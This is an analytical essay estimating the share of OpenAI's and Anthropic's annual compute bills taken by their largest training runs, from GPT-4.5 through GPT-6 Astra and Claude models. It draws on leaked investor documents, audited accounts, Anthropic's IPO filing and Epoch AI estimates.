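The GPT-4.5 run could have dominated OpenAI's plans while it lasted, even though it accounted for only 6 percent of the year's compute spending. The run took 122 days, a third of the year. If OpenAI spent evenly over the year, its compute bill for those days was about $2.3 billion, and GPT-4.5 accounted for about 17 percent of it.

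The next table shows the largest run's share of the compute bill for different run costs and bill sizes. The three bills correspond to research compute of $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion.

| Cost of the GPT-4.5 run | Bill of $5.8 billion | Bill of $6.8 billion | Bill of $8.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 million (all three inputs low) | 2.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| $205 million | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
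| $390 million (central) | 6.7% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| $750 million | 12.9% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| $1.19 billion (all three inputs high) | 20.5% | 17.5% | 13.5% |

The top and bottom rows are very unlikely. Epoch AI's low and high values are 10th and 90th percentiles, so each input has a one in ten chance of exceeding its high value. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. The rows for $205 million and $750 million are more useful because the true cost has an 80 percent probability of falling between them, if the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Dividing these costs by the $6.8 billion bill gives a largest-run share of 3 to 11 percent.

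The estimated share depends more on the cost of the run than on how research compute is accounted for. Moving from a one-year to a four-year schedule lowers the central estimate from 6.7 to 4.4 percent, a factor of 1.5, while the 80 percent range for the run's cost spans a factor of 3.7.

The same range of costs puts final runs at 6 to 17 percent of development compute. If development compute was only $4 billion, the central value rises from 9.4 to about 12 percent. With the highest cost for GPT-4.5 and the smallest development budget, final runs account for 32 percent, so they are a minority of development spending under every combination of these inputs. Denain and Wu have since used the same method to find small shares at two Chinese labs.

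OpenAI's data center power gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on the investor documents. The company had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and its computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2024, so it averaged around 216,000 over the year if growth was steady. A run on 63,000 H100s for 122 days would have used almost 10 percent of the year's capacity, but less than 6 percent of its compute spending.

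The two shares differ because of price. A bill of $6.8 billion for 216,000 H100-equivalents works out to about $3.60 an hour for each, well above the $2.12 assumed in the cost of the run. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI still rented many older chips, which cost more for the same amount of computing. In that case both shares can be right, one for money and the other for computing power. But OpenAI may also have paid more than $2.12 an hour for its H100s. At $3.60 an hour, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $660 million, and both shares would be nearly 10 percent. The power figures are rough, but they suggest 6 percent is more likely to be too low than too high.

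A discount would lower the run's share of the bill. Microsoft appears to have provided some of its investment in OpenAI as cloud credits, according to The Decoder, and TechStory relays earlier reports that credits covered most of the training. Credits don't change the share if OpenAI used them at market prices. If they bought H100 time for a third less than the $2.12 assumed here, the run cost about $260 million, or 3.8 percent of the bill.

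### The dispute over inference

Other evidence contradicts the $1.8 billion for inference more directly than any other part of the bill. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, Zitron reported from a different set of documents that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion in 2024 on inference on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Quarterly spending rose from $547 million in the first quarter to $1.47 billion in the fourth. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment.

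The higher figure had a precedent in The Information's reporting from July 2024, before the investor documents reached journalists. Efrati and Holmes's *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year* estimated OpenAI's inference costs at $4 billion. The article, as quoted in Willison (2024), cites a person with knowledge of the cluster that OpenAI rented from Microsoft. The cluster had the equivalent of 350,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and about 290,000 of them were running ChatGPT. Inference therefore used more than 80 percent of the cluster, but it makes up only about a quarter of the $6.8 billion bill. The cluster may not have included the chips that OpenAI used for large training runs.

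If OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on serving customers and another $5 billion on development, its total bill was about $8.8 billion, and GPT-4.5 accounted for 4.4 percent of it. But some of the inference in the Azure documents was probably for development, such as writing synthetic data or testing models.

The audited accounts support this reading. Zitron reported that OpenAI's 2024 cost of revenue, which should include computing for paying customers, was $2.65 billion. At least $1.1 billion of the Azure inference must therefore appear under another heading. The 2025 accounts give a better idea of which one, because they break down OpenAI's payments to Microsoft by heading. For all of 2025, Microsoft's charges were $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and less than $0.6 billion under marketing and administration. But Zitron's earlier documents show $8.67 billion of Azure inference by the end of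 September. If both leaks are accurate, OpenAI must have recorded at least $2 billion of that inference as research and development.

The same may be true of much of the gap in 2024. The $5 billion would then already include inference for development, and the total bill would stay near $7 billion. The bill for customers' inference could still be somewhat higher than $1.8 billion, since some of the inference for ChatGPT's free users may also be recorded outside cost of revenue. Cost of revenue and research and development together were $10.5 billion in 2024, so even if all of that had gone to compute, a $390 million run would still be 3.7 percent of the compute bill.

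In 2024 Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models at its own expense, for its Copilot products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion figure for OpenAI's inference excludes this spending. It expects the missing amount to be significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own inference spending, because OpenAI's products reportedly bring in more revenue than Microsoft's equivalents. Adding another $1.8 billion for Microsoft's inference would lower GPT-4.5's share of all compute spending on OpenAI's models to 4.5 percent.

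### What the other $4.5 billion bought

Subtracting the cost of the final runs from spending on development compute leaves about $4.5 billion. This remainder includes every kind of development work other than the final runs of models that OpenAI released or announced by March 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists this finding among its most popular of the year, under the heading "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments". The original analysis supports a weaker claim, because nobody has counted OpenAI's experiments.

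Some of that work may have been large training runs. The investor documents list $3 billion for training, more than six times the estimated cost of all the final runs. Either OpenAI counted many experiments as training, or it did large runs that are missing from Epoch AI's list of models.

OpenAI probably did at least one such run. Seetharaman's report describes at least two large runs for Orion, each of which fell short of the researchers' hopes. OpenAI released only one model from the project, so at least one of these runs, or part of it, counts as preparation in Epoch AI's breakdown. If OpenAI paid for two full runs in 2024 at $390 million each, the runs and the smaller models together cost about $860 million, or 17 percent of development compute. At the newspaper's figure of half a billion dollars each, the share is 22 percent. The report doesn't date the runs, though, so OpenAI may have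 spent some of the money in 2023.

Whether to count a failed run depends on the question. Someone estimating how much a competitor could save by copying the finished recipe should leave it out, because the competitor would not need to repeat the failure. For predicting how large a run a lab can afford, a full-scale run that disappointed its developers is as informative as one that became a product. Counting the failed run would raise the largest-run share only if it had cost more than the released one, because the share includes only the most expensive run.

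The $4.5 billion also includes any training done in 2024 for models released after March 2025, including any early work on GPT-5. Part of what looks like exploration in 2024 may therefore be the first months of a later model's final run, which could raise the final-run share of development compute by an unknown amount. Denain and Wu also leave out models that OpenAI sold privately without a public release. This omission is less of a concern, because they think any such models probably needed only a little extra training on top of a released one.

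Even under generous assumptions, two Orion runs at $500 million each plus the smaller models would account for only about $1.1 billion of the $3 billion that OpenAI labeled as training. The other $1.9 billion would have to be smaller runs or work on models still to come, and none of the research compute would have gone to final runs.

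## OpenAI since 2025: GPT-5 and its successors

OpenAI's compute spending rose from roughly $6.8 billion in 2024 to about $16 billion in 2025, and the company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Its largest training runs have probably not grown as fast. GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it probably accounted for less than 2.5 percent of 2025 compute spending. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is OpenAI's largest run so far and probably accounted for 2 to 5 percent of 2026 compute spending. No cost estimate is public for either run, or for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, so any estimate of their shares has to rely on comparisons with GPT-4.5 and the little that OpenAI has said about its chips.

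### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run

Until GPT-5, each numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, if its cluster matched the central estimate and ran at 30 percent utilization. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain.

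The argument is that the methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, and much cheaper, because labs had been spending so little on post-training. In Epoch AI's simplified example, a lab spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, so tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million and tripling post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a lab cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance, which would reduce the example's total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold figure is rough and depends on the benchmark.

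Post-training that needs little compute explains how a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods at full scale. It could have given GPT-4.5 much more post-training, but this would have been slow because a larger model takes more time and compute for each attempt at a task in reinforcement learning. The experiments needed to get the method working would also have taken more compute. Alternatively, OpenAI could have post-trained a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the training data or the experimental results to do this well.

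More time might have solved both problems. But Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

Epoch AI gives less weight to the cost of serving a large model, since OpenAI could have trained one and then distilled it, meaning trained a smaller model to imitate it. This may understate the role of serving costs. OpenAI would still have had to pay to train the large model first, inference took about half of its compute in 2025, and it had just seen how expensive GPT-4.5 was to serve.

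Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development compute was probably higher than GPT-4.5's once experiments are included, because OpenAI's annual spending on development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A smaller final run and a larger development budget both lower the final run's share of development compute.

### The share in 2025

The $16 billion bill for 2025 comes from media reports that Epoch AI cites. Audited accounts that Zitron obtained show a similar amount, $17.2 billion, in OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft that year. That total includes $10.59 billion for research and development, and may include some spending on things other than computing. But OpenAI was also starting to use other cloud companies, so $16 billion is more likely to be slightly low than much too high.

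The projection for development compute was $9 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between development and inference, which implies $8 billion. The research charges from Microsoft give the highest figure, $10.59 billion, and Zitron believes they most likely refer to training.

If GPT-5 cost no more than the $390 million estimated for GPT-4.5, it took at most 2.4 percent of OpenAI's $16 billion compute bill and, before adding the year's other final runs, at most 4 to 5 percent of development compute. GPT-4.5 could have cost half or twice that estimate, which would halve or double these ceilings. The decline from 2024 doesn't depend on the estimate, because OpenAI's bill grew about 2.4-fold. Any largest run that cost no more than GPT-4.5 therefore took less than half of GPT-4.5's share.

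One weakness of Epoch AI's argument is that it concerns FLOP, and a run with fewer FLOP can cost as much if more of them go to reinforcement learning, which has low utilization. Suppose GPT-5 used 10^26 FLOP, half of GPT-4.5's total, split evenly between pre-training at 30 percent utilization and reinforcement learning at 10 percent. On H100s, pre-training would take 47 million GPU-hours and reinforcement learning 140 million. At $2.12 an hour, the run would cost about $400 million, the same as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 could therefore have used much less compute than GPT-4.5 and still be close to the 2.4 percent ceiling.

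Synthetic data complicates the comparison further. Epoch AI points out that a larger model could write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger model's. The definition of a final run used for GPT-4.5 would exclude the larger model's compute, so some of the compute that made GPT-5 good would count as development compute.

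GPT-5 may not have been the largest run of 2025 either. OpenAI could have started training a later model before the end of the year, or trained a large one that it never released. To match GPT-4.5's 5.7 percent share, such a run would have needed to cost $0.9 billion to $1 billion, depending on whether the bill was $16 billion or $17.2 billion.

OpenAI had enough chips for a billion-dollar training run. At $2.12 an hour, $1 billion rents about 160,000 H100s for 122 days, the central estimate for the length of the GPT-4.5 run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000, so the run would have occupied 18 percent of it for four months. Single sites were also getting large enough. Lee (2025) calculated that in December 2025 the world's largest data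 center could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4 each month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that is enough for two GPT-4.5 runs a month. So a billion-dollar run was possible in 2025, but there is no evidence that OpenAI carried one out.

By the same fleet estimate, OpenAI's $16 billion bill for 2025 covered an average of 900,000 H100-equivalents, or about $2.03 an hour for each. The same calculation gave $3.60 for 2024. Because the 2025 average is close to the $2.12 assumed for GPT-4.5, a run's share of OpenAI's computing power that year should have been about the same as its share of compute spending.

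### How large the 2026 bill is

Greg Brockman testified in May that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law. That is roughly three times what it spent in 2025, in line with its recent growth. But the figure was a plan, and OpenAI's finances changed over the following months.

In a July presentation, OpenAI put its spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In February, it had told investors about $600 billion. The two figures may cover different categories, since the earlier one was described only as compute. The July total averages $171 billion a year, so most of the money must fall after 2026, and the increase is weak evidence about spending in 2026 itself.

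The Information's more recent *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026. The company expected to burn $45 billion in cash that year, roughly 80 percent more than forecast, so the forecast must have been about $25 billion. If the entire $20 billion difference went to compute on top of Brockman's figure, the compute bill would be $70 billion. This is a generous upper limit, because weaker revenue or other costs could account for much of the difference.

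Quarterly results suggest a figure closer to the plan. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cited a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for OpenAI's quarterly operating loss. If both numbers are for the same quarter, OpenAI's costs were $23.5 billion. In 2025, OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute, which was 47 percent of its total costs. At the same proportion, it spent about $11 billion on compute in the quarter, or $44 billion at an annual rate. Compute's share of costs may have changed since 2025, but $50 billion still looks like a reasonable denominator.

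### GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that scaling post-training had taken little extra compute only because post-training started so small. Epoch AI cited an estimate that labs could scale it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months. After that, each further increase would add substantially to the compute used by the whole run, so labs that want better models would need bigger runs again. OpenAI was also about to get far more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that the prediction could be wrong if good pre-training data or tasks for reinforcement learning ran short.

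The prediction appears correct. At the launch briefing, OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called Astra the company's largest-scale training run (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). It was also the first model that OpenAI pre-trained on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data center in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). OpenAI did not give the run's length, FLOP or cost.

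Even if "largest-scale" refers to the number of chips rather than total compute, Astra would have passed GPT-4.5 on compute quickly. The Texas site uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. 100,000 of them running at 30 percent utilization do about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so they would match GPT-4.5's total in a month. The same number of H100s would take about 11 weeks.

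Astra reversed the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, but did not return to the earlier hundredfold increases between generations. If its pre-training lasted 122 days, it used about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 10^27 FLOP that would have kept GPT-5 on the earlier trend.

### Whether the largest run kept its share in 2026

A run needs to cost about $2.9 billion to take the same share of $50 billion that GPT-4.5 took of the 2024 bill. The requirement has grown much faster than the known runs:

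| Year | Compute bill | Cost of a run with a 5.7% share | Evidence on the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $390 million | GPT-4.5, about $390 million |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $910 million | GPT-5, probably less compute than GPT-4.5 |
| 2026 | $50 billion | $2.9 billion | GPT-6 Astra, more than 100,000 GPUs for pre-training |

The simplest way to estimate Astra's share is to compare its chips with OpenAI's whole fleet. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, from 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The fleet would then average about 3.8 million over the year. If pre-training used 100,000 Blackwell chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, for 122 days:

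share of the year's compute = (250,000 × 122) ÷ (3.8 million × 365) ≈ 2.2 percent

If pre-training took the same share of a $50 billion bill, it cost about $1.1 billion. For pre-training alone to cost $2.9 billion, it would have needed about 260,000 chips for the same four months, or 100,000 chips for more than ten months. It would be odd for Clark to say only "more than 100,000" if Astra had run on 260,000 chips, though OpenAI's plans for the Texas site include enough chips for a cluster that size.

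The 2.2 percent excludes reinforcement learning, which could add a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the result of big bets on both reinforcement learning and pre-training. If the two stages cost the same, the whole run cost about $2.2 billion, or 4.4 percent of the bill. To bring the run to $2.9 billion, reinforcement learning would need to have cost about 1.6 times as much as pre-training, which is possible given how fast labs have been scaling it.

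One small piece of evidence indicates how OpenAI divided its reinforcement learning compute before the launch. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning workloads it analyzed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. For these figures to be consistent, Astra-class models must have been using about a quarter of the total. Earlier security restrictions had reduced Astra's use, so its normal share was probably higher. Still, a month before the release, most of this compute was going to other models.

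The share could be considerably higher if measured over a different twelve months. OpenAI was already running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models in July, so most of the pre-training probably took place in the first half of 2026 or earlier, when the fleet was much smaller. If the fleet grew steadily within each year, it averaged about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the twelve months to the end of June. Pre-training would be 4.5 percent of compute over those twelve months, twice the figure for calendar 2026.

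The same adjustment also raises GPT-4.5's share, from nearly 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power in calendar 2024 to about 14 percent in the twelve months ending that September. On either basis, the share used by Astra's pre-training was less than a third of GPT-4.5's. If reinforcement learning doubled the run's compute, Astra's share would still be less than two thirds of GPT-4.5's. Matching GPT-4.5's share would therefore require a much bigger cluster, a much longer run or far more reinforcement learning than OpenAI has described.

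If the 2026 bill comes to $70 billion, a run costing $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion would be 1.6 to 3.1 percent of it. But OpenAI may already have started a larger run for Astra's successor, and that run could become the largest of 2026.

### Coding agents as a development cost

OpenAI's own researchers have also begun to use large amounts of inference, through coding agents that write and test programs, troubleshoot experiments and monitor training runs. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of this inference a day and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000, according to OpenAI. In total, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they ran for less total time than the researchers worked.

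Willison (2026) read OpenAI's chart as showing that the median rose from near zero in February to about $150 a day in June and about $600 in late August. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the recent doubling time at roughly one month.

Both OpenAI and Epoch AI value this use at API prices, the rates that outside developers pay. OpenAI's own cost is lower, because it sets those prices to make a profit. But when chips are scarce, the API price is a reasonable measure of the revenue that OpenAI gives up by letting its staff use those chips.

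OpenAI has not published the total, and the median is a poor guide to it because a few heavy users account for much of the spending. If daily use follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000 imply an average of about $3,800. Over 250 working days, that is roughly $950 million for every 1,000 people in the research organization. If the computing costs OpenAI half the API price, its cost per 1,000 people is about $475 million a year, more than the estimated cost of training GPT-4.5. That is about 1 percent of $50 billion, and the cost for 2026 would be lower because use was very low early in the year. But three more monthly doublings would raise the annual rate to $3.8 billion, above the $2.9 billion that a training run would have to cost to match GPT-4.5's share.

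This inference counts as development compute, so it adds to the denominator of both shares without adding to the final run. It is less clear how to classify inference by agents that supervise the final run itself, and Clark said that earlier models played a major role in supervising Astra's training. Agents may also increase how much compute experiments use. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more compute than when it began counting in January 2025.

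## Anthropic: Claude's training costs against the bill in its IPO filing

Anthropic has the best-documented compute spending of any leading lab. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, roughly $7 billion in 2025 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of these figures trace back to the accounts it published in October and November 2026 for its IPO.

The cost of its training runs is much less clear. Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost roughly 1 to 3 percent of the 2024 bill, but it may not have been that year's largest run. The accounts only support bounds on the training costs of the bigger models since then.

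### The bill since 2023

A company files a Form S-1 with American regulators before it first offers shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing's financial statements ran to the end of June and that an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. The interim statements for 2026 are unaudited.

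You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at $433 million for 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total in its title for the first half of 2026. Spending then rose 77.4 percent in the third quarter, to $9.863 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). That growth rate implies spending of $5.56 billion in the second quarter and $3.39 billion in the first.

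Published accounts of the filing describe 2025 mainly through ratios and growth rates, so the total takes a few steps:

- First quarter: Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the filing, gives revenue of $376 million and compute costs of $2.51 per dollar of revenue. That makes $944 million.
- Second quarter: Parekh also reports that compute costs grew 300 percent from this quarter to the same quarter of 2026. A quarter of $5.56 billion is $1.39 billion.
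- Third quarter: spending over nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, from 2025 to 2026, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026). The first nine months of 2025 therefore cost about $4.4 billion, and subtracting the first two quarters leaves about $2.1 billion.
- Fourth quarter: spending probably fell between the $2.1 billion of the quarter before and the $3.4 billion of the quarter after. Steady growth would make it $2.6 billion.

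The total for 2025 is then about $7.0 billion, and between $6.5 billion and $7.8 billion for any fourth quarter in that range.

The 2024 bill is harder to estimate. If spending grew by the same percentage every quarter from 2023 to early 2025, it was about $1.7 billion. Aigazine describes internal projections in which server spending was around 600 percent of revenue in 2024, which would be $2.3 billion on that year's revenue of $386 million. These are probably the projections behind Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*. In the same projections, server spending in 2025 is about 140 percent of revenue, or $6.4 billion, slightly below the reconstructed total. The projections therefore seem roughly right, though a forecast of server costs may not cover the same things as the line in the accounts.

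| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | Reported |
| 2024 | $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion | Interpolation and internal projections |
| 2025 | About $7.0 billion | Ratios and growth rates, with the fourth quarter interpolated |
| First half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | Reported |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.863 billion | Reported |

According to the same filing, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The payments are spread over many years, so this total can't be used as the denominator for annual spending. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of it in the twelve months after September 2026. That is 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized bill, so the bill is likely to keep growing quickly.

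### What the line covers

Most of the bill is for rented computing. Anthropic gets its computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's bill, unlike OpenAI's, also includes the computing behind sales on the cloud companies' platforms.

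Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs don't include salaries. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure made up 56 percent of all operating costs that quarter, or 64 percent without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The word "infrastructure" suggests that some of this money went to things other than AI chips, such as storage. If so, any training run's share of spending on chips is slightly higher than its share of compute and infrastructure costs.

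When a lab rents its computing, its annual expense is close to the cost of the computing it used that year, which avoids the problem with capital expenditure. The two figures may diverge under Anthropic Direct, a program in which outside partners will build and run dedicated sites and Anthropic will lease the chips in them. Rent over the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion, excluding interest. If the interest appears elsewhere in the accounts, the annual expense will leave out part of the cost of the computing.

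Compute prices also became uneven in 2026. About half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, went to compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic has not disclosed the premium, but a rough estimate is possible from its accounts. In the second quarter, it earned about $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent on compute. At that rate, the third quarter's revenue of $16.956 billion would have required $8.2 billion of compute, and Anthropic spent $1.7 billion more. If the premium explains the whole gap, the $5.0 billion bought what $3.3 billion would have bought under multi-year contracts, so short-term compute cost about 50 percent more.

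That guess could easily be wrong in either direction. The premium would be larger if Anthropic's underlying efficiency improved during the quarter, as the company says it did, and smaller if Anthropic expanded research faster than sales, as it may have.

A lab would probably schedule its biggest run on capacity it had secured long in advance, and use expensive short-term chips for sudden customer demand. If short-term chips carried a 50 percent premium, the run's share of the quarter's compute would be about a fifth larger than its share of the spending, so a run that took 5 percent of the spending would use about 6 percent of the compute.

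### Development and customers

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. By that estimate, serving customers cost less than $3.0 billion, and development compute cost at least about $6 billion if it made up the rest. The development figure could be somewhat lower if Anthropic puts part of the bill, such as inference for free users, in a third category.

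Anthropic spent a much larger share of its compute budget on development than OpenAI, which spent about half in 2025. If both labs devoted the same percentage of their development compute to their largest run, that run's share of total compute spending would be about a third higher at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

Before the filing, the best breakdown of Anthropic's spending was Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, which used reporting by The Information from that December. Anthropic's "optimistic" projections were for $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, which implied total expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported a model training cost of $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI took to mean all development compute. The reported gross margin was 40 percent, so the direct cost of providing the service was 60 percent of revenue,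 or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treated all of that as inference, for a total of $6.8 billion of compute.

The estimate holds up well. Revenue turned out to be $4.6 billion, and the reconstructed compute bill of $7.0 billion is 3 percent above Epoch AI's figure, well within the uncertainty about the fourth quarter. Compute's share of expenses is also close, at 70 percent for 2025 in Epoch AI's figures and an implied 71 percent for the first half of that year in the filing. In that half, compute was $2.3 billion, and total expenses were the sum of about $1.2 billion in revenue and a $2.1 billion operating loss.

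The totals match well, but that doesn't confirm the split between training and inference. Inference was 40 percent of compute in 2025 on Epoch AI's numbers, but less than a third in the first half of 2026 according to the filing, even though revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. One would expect that growth to raise inference's share. The share must have fallen partly because serving became much cheaper relative to what customers paid. At 60 cents per dollar of revenue, inference in the first half of 2026 would have cost $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. The filed figures imply that it cost less than 18 cents per dollar.

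But the two sources may also divide costs differently. A gross margin can reflect costs besides computing, such as payment processing and support. If it does here, Epoch AI's $2.7 billion for inference was too high, and some of the difference belonged to development. The $4.1 billion for development compute in 2025 is therefore a reasonable estimate with unknown error, while the total is fairly reliable.

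### What Anthropic has said about the cost of its models

The most specific statement about Claude's training costs comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he described as a mid-sized model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He declined to give an exact number.

The amount is plausible. At $2 per GPU-hour and 30 percent utilization, $30 million buys about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little less than the rough figure for GPT-4. Amodei didn't define the cost, but he probably meant the final run and not the research behind it, because he was comparing it with the cost that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had published for training one model.

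He also wrote that the training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier, which means roughly February to April 2024. The whole run therefore falls within one calendar year, and a share makes sense. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million:

- lowest share = $20 million ÷ $2.3 billion ≈ 0.9 percent
- highest share = $50 million ÷ $1.7 billion ≈ 2.9 percent

A cost of $30 million would be between 1.3 and 1.8 percent of the calendar year's bill. That share is low partly because Anthropic's spending was growing about 40 percent a quarter and most of the year's bill came after the run had ended. If growth was steady, Anthropic spent around $700 million in the twelve months to the end of April 2024, and $30 million is about 4 percent of that.

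These figures may not give the share for Anthropic's largest run. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, for later that year, but never released it. If Anthropic did train Opus, the run probably cost more than Sonnet's. An unreleased model's run doesn't count as a final run, but it could be a better guide than Sonnet's to the largest run Anthropic could afford. A $100 million run, for example, would be 4 to 6 percent of the 2024 bill.

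In February 2025, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cost a few tens of millions of dollars and used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that future models would be much bigger. Anthropic released the model that month, so much of the work may have taken place in 2024. Even $50 million would be less than 1 percent of the 2025 bill.

Amodei gave much larger figures in a mid-2024 podcast interview with Nicolai Tangen, saying that models then cost about $100 million to train and that some in training were closer to $1 billion. He was talking about the industry, though people sometimes quote these figures as Anthropic's costs. A $1 billion run would have taken 43 to 59 percent of Anthropic's 2024 compute spending. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI was probably training at the time of the interview, seems to have cost about $390 million.

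The $100 million figure is more believable for Anthropic. Its largest released model at the time was Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024, so most of the training probably took place in 2023. If that run cost $100 million, all of it in 2023, it made up 23 percent of Anthropic's bill that year, close to GPT-4's share of OpenAI's bill in 2022. However, Amodei didn't say in the interview which model the figure referred to, so it may not apply to Opus.

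In a 2025 interview with Stripe president John Collison, Amodei explained the economics of AI labs using a simplified example of a company that trains a $100 million model in 2023, a $1 billion model in 2024 and a $10 billion model in 2025. Anthropic's accounts show that these figures can't be its own, because the 2025 run would have cost $3 billion more than its entire compute bill for that year.

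### Bounds for the larger models

Anthropic has not published training costs for the bigger models it has released since then, in its Opus, Mythos and Fable lines. An S-1 shows investors what the company spends on development, but it doesn't have to break that spending down by model.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development compute in 2025, or 59 percent of that year's compute bill. No run that year can have cost more than this, but the limit is too high to help much. It is more informative to calculate what a run would have to cost to match the shares estimated for OpenAI. The 2026 bill would be $29 billion if fourth-quarter spending stays at the third quarter's level, and $36 billion if it grows by another 77 percent.

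| Year | Anthropic's bill | Run that matches GPT-4.5's share (5.7%) | Run that matches GPT-4's share (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | $25 million | $82 million |
| 2024 | $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion | $100 million to $130 million | $320 million to $440 million |
| 2025 | About $7.0 billion | $400 million | $1.3 billion |
| 2026 | $29 billion to $36 billion | $1.7 billion to $2.1 billion | $5.5 billion to $6.8 billion |

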